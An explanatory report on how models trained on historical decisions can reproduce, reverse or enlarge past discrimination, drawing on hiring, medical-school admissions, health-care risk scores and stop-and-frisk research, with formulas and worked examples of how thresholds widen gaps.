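# Bias amplification in automated decisions: how models trained on historical data enlarge past discrimination, and why it is hard to detect

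## What changes when a model trained on past decisions replaces people

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or help someone make them. Employers use it to sort job applications, banks to approve loans, welfare agencies to check claims, and police forces to choose where to patrol. Many of these systems contain a statistical model, a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. These records, or historical data, show what people decided and what happened afterwards. Some of those people discriminated, and a model fitted to their decisions can weaken the discrimination, carry it forward at the same strength, or enlarge it. Researchers call the last of these bias amplification.

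The change from people to models is easy to see in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, cites a 2025 survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the regulator also explains that software may search an application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then score or rank it. If the score falls below a set threshold, the employer may reject the applicant before any recruiter has read the application.

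### One application, from records to rejection

Suppose a woman applies for a sales job at a chain of shops that assesses applicants with a model trained on its records of 20,000 earlier applicants. The records include input features such as qualifications, years of experience, gaps between jobs and postcode. The chain also had to choose a target, the recorded quantity that the model predicts. It chose whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview, but it could have chosen first-year sales or punctuality. The choice matters. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that a target such as punctuality can penalise people who live far from work because they are poor.

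*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) divides the software into a trainer and a screener. The trainer uses the 20,000 records to produce the screener, which scores each new applicant. Applicants deal only with the screener, but people make most of their choices when setting up the trainer: which records to use, which features to include and which target to predict.

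What should the score be? *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the ideal version as

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where X stands for the features and Y for the target. In words, r(x) is the share of people with features x whose target value is "yes". Few past applicants match the woman on every feature, so the trainer has to estimate her score from people who resemble her. It comes out at 0.34.

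A decision threshold turns that number into a yes or a no, and where it is set depends on the cost of mistakes. Let a be the cost of inviting someone whose true target value is "no", and b the cost of rejecting someone whose value is "yes". Inviting an applicant with score r costs a(1 − r) on average, and rejecting her costs br, so inviting is cheaper when r is above a/(a + b). If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a wasted interview costs the chain 2 and a missed applicant costs it 3, the threshold is 0.4. (A chain with forty interview slots might instead set the threshold so that forty people clear it.) The woman's score of 0.34 is below 0.4, so the system rejects her. That score estimates what the chain's recruiters would have done with her application, not whether she can sell.

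### Advising and deciding

The chain could let the model reject her outright, or it could show her score to a manager who makes the decision. UK law treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". According to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's 2026 report on recruitment, the test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Until 5 February 2026, the law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from three exceptions. It now allows most of them if the employer applies safeguards, such as a right to contest the result and to ask for human intervention, according to the report's *Introduction*.

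Employers often misjudge whether their software supports a decision or makes it. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers about their recruitment tools. Most believed that the tools merely supported a human decision, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably letting the software decide. In one of its case studies, a hiring manager sees every candidate's answers alongside a red, amber or green score. Her training tells her to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them, so the model decides those rejections even though she submits them.

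The figure of 16 out of 37 does not represent employers in general, because the regulator chose firms that already looked likely to use such tools. Its evidence came from voluntary conversations, not audits, according to the full report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026). The case study still matters for discrimination because it shows people reviewing the candidates the model favours but not those it rejects. Zuiderveen Borgesius likewise sees many of the same discrimination risks in full and partial automation, since staff who lack the time, context or skill to disagree tend to follow the computer.

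### Terms for comparing groups

A handful of terms recur whenever researchers ask how such a system treats different people.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | People who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination | Women who apply to the shop chain |
| Proxy | A recorded quantity that stands in for another | A postcode, in a city where neighbourhoods differ by race |
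| Disparity | A difference between groups in decisions or in errors, whether or not it is unjust | The model invites 30% of men and 22% of women |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 applicants who score 0.3, 30 have a target value of "yes" |
| False positive rate | The share of true "no" cases that the model marks "yes" | The model invites 30 of the 200 applicants whose value is "no": 15% |
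| False negative rate | The share of true "yes" cases that the model marks "no" | The model rejects 20 of the 100 applicants whose value is "yes": 20% |

The meaning of "positive" varies by application. In hiring it usually means the good result, so a false negative is a lost opportunity. Lenders who predict default usually call the default the positive, so a false positive is the error that hurts the applicant. *Classification* describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion. The chapter also cautions against reading a calibrated score as a fact about one person. Of the 100 applicants who score 0.3, 30 will have a "yes", but calibration doesn't show which 30.

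Calibration and both error rates compare a model's output with the recorded target, even when that target is wrong. If the shop chain's recruiters used to turn away capable women, the records list each of them as a "no". A model that rejects similar women today makes no error by these measures and can be perfectly calibrated.

### The people a model replaces

Recruiters' own accounts are a poor guide to how often they discriminate. People accused of discrimination may lie, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that people often do not know why they chose as they did. Economists instead use correspondence experiments, in which they send employers fictitious applications, vary some trait at random, and count the replies.

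*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports one such experiment. The researchers applied to 108 firms, nearly all of them Fortune 500 companies or their subsidiaries, which together employed about 15 million people. At each firm they aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different US county. Each vacancy was to receive four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it belong to one race. Software assigned the names at random, along with work histories, schools, ages and other details, so a reliable difference in replies between the two groups of names has to come from how employers respond to the name.

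The economists sent 83,643 applications. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Applicants with white names were therefore 9% more likely to be contacted. Most earlier experiments found a larger relative gap, and a review that the economists cite found that white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks. The economists suggest that very large firms may discriminate less. Applicants in their experiment also heard back unusually often.

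The racial gap in contact rates varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5%. The estimated gap ranged from 0.9 percentage points in engineering services to 4.0 among car dealers and related services. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical standard under which about one of the 23 should be a false positive. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

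The experiment is a limited measure of human judgement. It covers only entry-level jobs and stops at the first contact, so it misses what happens at interview. The replies were also not purely human, since 83 of the 108 firms took applications through an outside hiring platform, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. But the choice of platform explained little of the difference in racial gaps between firms. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between platforms and 1.9 between firms, so platforms accounted for about a tenth of the variance.

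The gap in callbacks was smaller at firms that called applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment. This correlation may have other causes. A model centralises decisions almost completely, replacing hundreds of local recruiters with one formula, which may resemble the fairest of them or the least fair. A model is also easier to test. The economists needed more than 80,000 applications to learn how firms respond to a name on average, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a screening model can change one feature of one application and run it again.

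### Bigger than what?

To say that a model amplifies bias is to compare its disparity with some other disparity, and researchers use at least three baselines.

Computer scientists usually measure bias amplification against the training data. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) describes it as a model's tendency to enlarge the biases in the data it learned from, and credits Zhao and colleagues (2017) with the first measure of it. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions more often for some groups than the training data would suggest. This is a low standard. Under it, a model that exactly reproduces a discriminatory record does not amplify bias, as *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out.

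An employer or a court may care more about how the model's decisions compare with the decisions that the replaced recruiters would have made on the same applicants. Whether models do better or worse is disputed, and there is evidence for both.

The remaining baseline is an earlier round of the same system. A model's decisions can shape the data it learns from next, which is called a feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that corrections for bias that work at first often become less effective after several rounds, because the loop perpetuates or even reinforces the bias.

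Different baselines can give different results for the same model. Suppose the shop chain trains its screener on records from all its branches and installs it at a branch whose recruiters were harsher on women than the chain as a whole. A year later, it retrains the screener on the first year's decisions. Suppose also that equally qualified men and women apply throughout, so a change in the applicants cannot explain a change in the gap.

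| | Men invited | Women invited | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, all branches | 30% | 24% | 6 |
| Recruiters replaced at this branch | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Model, first year | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Model, second year | 30% | 21% | 9 |

In its first year, the model amplifies the bias in its training data, widening the gap from 6 points to 8. But its gap is 2 points smaller than that of the recruiters it replaced. Both comparisons are accurate, so a critic could cite the first and the chain's lawyers the second. In the second year, the gap grows to 9 points. The model has now been trained on its first-year decisions, so this is amplification relative to both the previous year and the new training data. Women at this branch still do slightly better than they did under the recruiters.

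The people a model replaces also discriminate more at some employers than at others. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of the firms from their experiment. In their simplest grading, the racial gap in contact rates averaged 24% at the firms with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best. A screening model with a 10% gap would reduce the gap at a typical firm in the worst group but more than triple it at a typical firm in the best.

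Even with the baseline settled, the size of the effect can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The 2.1-point gap in the 2022 experiment was 9% of the Black contact rate. An earlier experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kline and colleagues cite for comparison, found a 2.4-point gap, which came to 23% because only about one in ten Black applicants heard back. A model that invites fewer people overall can therefore narrow the gap in points while widening it in proportion. The rest of this report states the baseline for every claim of amplification.

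## How past discrimination enters the data and the target

The shop chain trained its model to predict whether a recruiter would invite an applicant, so the target included its recruiters' prejudices. If it had chosen first-year sales instead, the target would have understated how well women sell if store managers gave them the quieter shifts. The chain would also have had sales figures only for people it had hired, so its recruiters would still have decided who appeared in the data. A target can be a biased decision or a poor proxy for what matters, and discrimination can also affect who appears in the data. These three problems need different remedies, and the last can even raise a model's scores for the group that people discriminated against.

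### Copying a biased decision

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had this problem long before machine learning was common. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first screening of applications. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, report that the program was meant to save work and, the school hoped, remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen analysed how the staff chose applicants and kept adjusting the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90–95% with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

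The application form did not ask about race, so the program deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave women and ethnic minority applicants lower scores, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so these 60 would be at most 4% of those it rejected without an interview.

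The employee put negative weights for being female and for being non-Caucasian into the program by hand, because they brought its choices closer to the selectors' (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). Training software now finds correlations between such traits and past decisions automatically, so a model can acquire the same weights without anyone choosing them.

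The program probably did not amplify the selectors' bias. Lowry and Macpherson conclude that it merely reflected bias already in the system, and the Commission wrote that it "replicated the discrimination" of the selectors. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since a program can agree with a panel about almost every applicant and still put the few whose race decided the outcome at a greater disadvantage. But it helps explain why the program seemed to work, because the school judged the program by its agreement with the panel's grades and so counted copying the panel's prejudice as accuracy.

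Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a better-known but less clear case. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company began building models in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but it could not be sure they would not penalize other terms, and it disbanded the team. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters did not specify the target, so it is unclear whether the models copied recruiters' decisions or learned from a pool with few women in it.

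A model can copy the decisions of people outside the organisation that uses it. Research in 2013 found that Google showed more advertisements suggesting an arrest record in searches for African-American-sounding names than in searches for white-sounding ones. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that Google's system favoured the advertisements that attracted the most clicks, in which case the prejudice came from the public.

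### Predicting cost to find illness

A target can also mislead when it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the person. Many US hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to pick out the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product and had unusually full access to its inputs, scores and target. They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a risk score above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

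Although the software did not use race, Black patients at the 97th percentile of its scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The cause was the software's target, which was next year's medical spending rather than the illness hospitals wanted to find. The software predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore close to unbiased by the usual test of calibration. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, so a model that predicted cost correctly had to underestimate Black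 patients' illness.

Equally ill people cost different amounts even though all of them had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer people may still lack transport or be unable to leave work or children to see a doctor. They also cite evidence of prejudice among doctors and of lower trust among Black patients. The disparity in cost therefore reflects past differences both in medical care and in how people were treated.

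To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
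| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed by less than five percentage points. A developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted could have justified choosing any of these targets.

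The study's most quoted result is larger, but it comes from a simulation. If Black and white patients with the same score were equally sick, the Black share of patients the hospital automatically put forward would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

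The software reproduced the spending gap without enlarging it, so this is not amplification relative to the training data. Doctors saw the scores before choosing patients, so the study does not show what they would have done on their own, but it does show that they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Selecting the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have made the figure 29.2%.

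### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

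The company publicly defended the product, which Government Technology identified as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, but the researchers objected to using cost as the target. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported that Optum also called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost data to select patients. That is a fairer point, though doctors made only a small difference at the hospital in the study, which counts against it. New York regulators opened an investigation and, in a letter quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, called the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not".

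Other companies checked their own products. Milliman, which sells competing risk models, tested two of them on data from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and found no indication of racial bias. The test was not independent, and because both models predict from diagnoses, the result doesn't apply to models that rely on past spending. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method for detecting a bad target earlier. Its developers tried it on the cost problem and report that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table.

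Other parts of US health care still use spending as a measure of need. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), payments to Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, depend on past spending patterns that reflect unequal access to care. Researchers used claims from more than 4.3 million people to test two corrections, one built into the payment formula and one applied afterwards.

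In 2026 the US health department stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral rule can be discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Ranking patients by expected cost, without using race, is a neutral rule that could be discriminatory in this sense.

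### When a better target is not available

Hospitals have diagnoses, so they can replace cost with a measure closer to illness. Courts have no such option when predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime, because they observe arrests and convictions but not offences. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) argue that a developer who has to use a proxy should sometimes give the model less information.

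If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives where the police patrol heavily, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because heavy patrols turn more offences into arrests. If where people live has little direct effect on whether they offend, living in the heavily policed area predicts more future arrests but fewer future offences. Adding neighbourhood to the model then makes it predict arrests better and offences worse. The general rule is to leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy (here, arrests) in one direction and with the true outcome (offences) in the other.

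Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this to a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 inputs, including past spending, race, sex and age, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

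The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the true outcome, which the developer usually can't observe. For criminal justice, the researchers had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions, using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies. Including neighbourhood in the model helped under some of the assumptions and hurt under others.

### Discrimination over who is in the data

Suppose now that the target is exactly what matters and that everyone measures it honestly. A company wants to predict which applicants from two equally able groups, A and B, will succeed in a job. In each group, half the applicants impress at interview, and 80% of those would succeed. Of the other half, 40% would succeed, so the overall success rate is 60% in both groups.

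Suppose a hiring manager is prejudiced against group B. He hires every applicant from group A but only the half of group B who impress in interviews. The company's files record each applicant's group but not how the interview went. A model trained on these files will learn different things depending on what the company trains it to predict.

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for A | Score for B | Score for B if the manager had hired everyone |
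|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People hired | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Success, with everyone not hired counted as a failure | All applicants | 60% | 40% | 60% |

In the top row, prejudice raised group B's score. The data include only the members of B who impressed the manager, so their record is better than that of the group as a whole. In the middle row, the model copies the manager's decisions, as the program at St George's copied those of its selectors. The 40% in the bottom row is the average of 80% for the hired half and 0% for the rejected half, whom the company recorded as failures without giving them a chance.

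Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out* that this pattern is general. They call the result in the top row bias reversal, meaning that the more past decision-makers discriminated against a group, the more favourable the model becomes to it. The opposite is bias inheritance, where more discrimination makes the model less favourable to the group. Both terms describe how B's score differs from what it would have been under a fairer manager.

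Their main example is police searches. An officer sees features X that the police record, such as a pedestrian's age and the time and place of the stop, and others, U, that they don't, such as how the person behaved. Let Y be 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer and a search costs c. Prejudice gives the officer an extra payoff τ from searching a Black pedestrian (R = 1) and nothing extra from searching a white one (R = 0). The officer therefore searches when

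E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

The left side is the officer's estimate of the chance of finding contraband. The right side is the threshold for that estimate, which is lower for Black pedestrians. Economists call this taste-based discrimination because the officer estimates the chance correctly but applies a different threshold.

A data scientist then trains a model on the searches. Outcomes exist only for people whom officers searched, a situation known as selective labels. Take Black pedestrians who share the same recorded features x. Let μ be their average risk, and let V be the amount by which the unrecorded features raise or lower the officer's estimate for a particular person. The officer searches when μ + V ≥ c − τ, so the average outcome in the data is

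E[Y | x, R = 1, searched] = μ + E[V | V ≥ c − τ − μ].

As prejudice increases, a larger τ lowers the cutoff for V, so officers search more Black pedestrians who gave them little cause for suspicion. Adding people with lower values of V can only reduce the average or leave it unchanged. The model's prediction for Black pedestrians falls towards μ and reaches it when officers search all of them. Predictions for white pedestrians stay the same because τ does not affect their cutoff.

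Hiring works the same way with the sign changed. A prejudiced manager raises the bar, so fewer members of the group enter the data, but those who do are stronger in ways that the files do not show. The proof also covers officers whose estimates contain random error, provided the errors meet a technical condition. (Cowgill, whom Rambachan and Roth cite, argues that enough such noise lets a model improve on human decisions.)

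For the other two targets, Rambachan and Roth prove that the model inherits the officers' prejudice. A model that predicts whether officers will search someone directly reproduces their lower bar for searching Black pedestrians. Predicting whether they will find contraband, with everyone they did not search counted as innocent, has a similar effect, because the more Black pedestrians they search, the more contraband they find on them. In both cases the data include every stop, but prejudice makes the target differ from what matters, which is whether the person was carrying contraband.

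### Testing the model on stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on public records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, covering over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people and split them at random into two parts. They fitted a model on one part to predict who was carrying contraband, using the officer's stated reason for the stop and other details such as age, build and place. They then used the model's predictions for the other part in place of an officer's judgement.

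The researchers then created prejudice of a known strength by setting a lower risk cutoff for Black people than for white people and treating anyone below their group's cutoff as if no search had taken place. They adjusted the cutoffs so that half the people in the data always counted as searched, while the Black share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%. Next, they hid the stated reasons, which became the unrecorded information, and trained a model on each of the three targets. As prejudice increased, the model trained on contraband found in searches placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk. The other two models, one predicting searches and the other counting people not searched as carrying nothing, placed more Black people there.

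The simulation shows that the effect still appears in finite data with realistic features. It doesn't show that a model trained on New York's actual searches would treat Black people well, because the researchers simulated the prejudice and gave it the form the theory assumes.

### When reversal fails

One of the three necessary conditions is that the company in the hiring example learns from selective labels, which cover only the people it hired. If it adds the rejected applicants to the data as failures, B's score drops from 80% to 40%.

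It also has to measure success without bias. Suppose supervisors are also prejudiced and credit group B with only three in four of its successes. B's recorded success rate then falls from 80% to 60%, the same as A's, and the reversal disappears. If they credit only half, B's recorded rate is 40%, below A's. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that police records can be biased in the same way if officers plant evidence on Black suspects or overlook it on white ones.

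Finally, the manager must have relevant information that the model lacks. If the company recorded who impressed at interview, a model of success among those hired would predict an 80% chance of success for impressive applicants from either group and 40% for unimpressive applicants from group A. It would have no data on unimpressive applicants from group B.

This last condition determines whether training only on selected people introduces error or removes it. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study medical data in which an untested patient counts as healthy, the same assumption as in the bottom row of the table. Women receive too few tests for heart disease, for example, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing them less often than men. In the setting Chang and Wiens analyse, the recorded features contain everything about the patient's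 illness that influences the decision to test, so with enough data, a model trained only on tested patients would estimate risk correctly. In Rambachan and Roth's setting, where doctors also notice things they do not write down, the same model would overestimate risk.

Chang and Wiens still prefer a different remedy, because tested patients may be few and differ from the rest. Their method trains a model on tested patients, uses it to estimate the probability of illness for everyone else, and retrains on the test results and estimates together, accounting for how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations and in a task based on hospital records of sepsis, it reduced bias between groups without making the model worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

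A model that reverses past discrimination can still be unfair and inaccurate. Both groups in the hiring example would succeed 60% of the time, so B's score of 80% is 20 points too high. A company that required a score of 70% would hire everyone from B and nobody from A. The same effect can hurt groups that people have favoured. If a manager lowers the hiring standard for a group, the people he hires from it will have a weaker record, and a model trained on that record may give the whole group lower scores.

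It is unclear how often these conditions hold in practice. Rambachan and Roth leave out discrimination based on stereotypes, which might work differently. They also note that hiring tools commonly use the human decision as the target. When employers use job performance instead, they often measure it by a supervisor's rating, which may also be biased. Inherited bias seems to be the more common result, at least in hiring.

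### Why deleting the protected attribute does not settle the matter

Removing race or sex from the data may not prevent discrimination, because other features can replace the missing one, sometimes in combination. Neither St George's application form nor the hospital software contained race, yet racial disparities resulted in both cases. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company finding that 90% of people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The company could deliberately discriminate against that group without mentioning skin colour. A model could also arrive at such a combination by itself.

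Suppose the two groups in the hiring example are equally large and the company replaces group membership with postcode. Nine in ten applicants from the north of the city belong to A, nine in ten from the south belong to B, and postcode carries no other information. A model that predicts hiring now scores northerners 95% and southerners 55%. Members of A average 91% and members of B 59%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 32. A model that predicts success among people hired still favours B, but by 12 points instead of 20. Deleting the attribute therefore reduces both inheritance and reversal but does not eliminate them.

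Some proxies for race can change which group benefits from prejudiced searches. Suppose officers who are more prejudiced search additional Black pedestrians whose other recorded features are typical of white pedestrians. Few of them are carrying contraband, so the model predicts a lower risk for everyone with those features, and most of the people who benefit are white.

Removing every proxy as well is seldom practical. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) note that a developer modelling parole decisions might delete ethnicity but keep the number of previous offences, which can itself reflect biased policing. They argue that because most data are biased to some extent, trying to remove biased data can leave a choice between discarding all of it and keeping the bias.

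Sometimes a model needs the protected attribute to undo discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college that predicts applicants' grades from teachers' recommendation letters. If teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils, a model given applicants' race can learn that these pupils earn better grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions. A model without race cannot make this correction. When the target is medical cost, however, including race would probably do harm, because the model could learn that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients and lower their scores further. The college's letters are biased, but its target is sound if grading is fair, whereas the hospital's target is itself biased.

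Results can be checked for discrimination only if someone has recorded the protected attribute, such as race, whether or not the model uses it. The Commission found St George's guilty of discrimination, yet 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at the Westminster medical school. These percentages were little evidence of how fairly either school selected students without the corresponding proportions among applicants, which nobody could calculate because the application form did not ask about racial origin. The Commission recommended adding that question. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the disparity in the hospital software only because the hospital had asked its patients about race.

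## Why training can enlarge a disparity already in the data

Trained models often widen the gap between groups in their training data, which is called bias amplification. A model that reproduced past decisions exactly would leave the gap unchanged. The gap can grow even when every score is correct, because the scores are probabilities that have to be converted into yes-or-no decisions.

### From scores to decisions

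Suppose a bank's loan officers used to approve 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, two groups of equal size. The bank trains a model on their decisions and approves everyone who scores above 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so they average 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and each group's scores roughly follow a bell curve.

The share of each group that clears the threshold depends on how widely the scores spread, which depends on how much the features reveal about each applicant. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold lies one standard deviation below A's average and one above B's. The model then approves about 84% of A and 16% of B, so a gap of 20 percentage points grows to 68.

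| What the features reveal | Standard deviation of scores | A approved | B approved | Gap in points | Agreement with the officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (all scores are 0 or 1) | 0.49 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 100% |
| A fair amount | 0.2 | 69% | 31% | 38 | 68% |
| A little | 0.1 | 84% | 16% | 68 | 62% |
| Only the applicant's group | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 60% |

The disparity grows because the model rounds each score to an approval or a rejection. Officers approved 55 of every 100 members of A who score 0.55, but the model approves all 100. They approved 45 of every 100 members of B who score 0.45, and the model rejects all 100. Most of A scores above the threshold and most of B below it, so rounding mainly adds approvals in A and removes them in B. The less the features reveal about individuals, the closer each score is to the group average, and the more the decision depends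 on that average. The same happens when the model uses a proxy for the group instead of the group itself.

Rounding is also the most accurate way for the bank to use these scores. When the model knows only the group, approving all of A and none of B matches the officers' decisions 60% of the time. The bank could keep the gap at 20 points by approving a random 60% of A and a random 40% of B, but then its decisions would match the officers' only 52% of the time.

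Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, prove a version of this for the best possible classifier. They compare the share of cases that a model labels "yes" with the share that really are "yes", so their measure concerns classes and not protected groups, but it can be applied to one group at a time. They assume that each feature follows a bell curve within each class and that the features are independent there. Let p be the share of cases in the larger class, and D the distance between the average "yes" and the average "no", measured in standard deviations. The best classifier then over-predicts the larger class by

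B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the classes are equally common, B is zero. If 75% of cases are "yes" and the two averages are only half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier answers "yes" about 99% of the time.

The same pattern appears in real data. In a dataset on drug use, 78% of people belonged to the larger class, and the two classes' averages were 0.86 standard deviations apart. The classifier put 90% of people in the larger class. In a breast cancer dataset, the averages were 1.81 standard deviations apart, and the larger class's share rose only from 63% to 65%. Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, in the sense that correcting a classifier that is already as accurate as possible would make it less accurate.

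### Measuring the growth of a gap

Computer scientists first measured the effect in image recognition. In the pictures that Zhao and colleagues used in 2017, the person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man, but Leino and colleagues recount that the model labeled the cook a woman five times as often as a man.

That first measure could record an increase in bias as a decrease. It classed ovens as a male object because men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens. But men appeared in about 71% of all the pictures, so ovens were in fact associated with women. When the model exaggerated that association, the measure showed a reduction in bias. Wang and Russakovsky corrected this flaw and separated two errors that the measure had combined: letting a person's group influence the prediction about the task, and letting the task influence a guess about the group. Only the first error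 matters to a bank, which has no reason to guess anyone's group.

For a single yes-or-no decision, their directional measure is

BiasAmp = (1/n) Σ s(a) × [P(Ŷ = 1 | a) − P(Y = 1 | a)].

Here n is the number of groups, Y is the recorded decision and Ŷ the model's. The sign s(a) is +1 if group a has more approvals than average in the data and −1 if it has fewer. For the bank's model with a standard deviation of 0.1, this gives

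½ × [(0.84 − 0.60) − (0.16 − 0.40)] = 0.24.

With two groups, the result is half the increase in the gap, here half of 48 points. Zero means the gap stayed the same, and a negative value means it narrowed.

Because the measure is in percentage points, it does not capture growth in the ratio between the two groups' approval rates. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 and the bank, short of money to lend, raises its threshold to 0.8, so that it now approves 16% of A and 2% of B. The measure is −0.03, even though members of A are now seven times as likely as members of B to get a loan, up from one and a half times.

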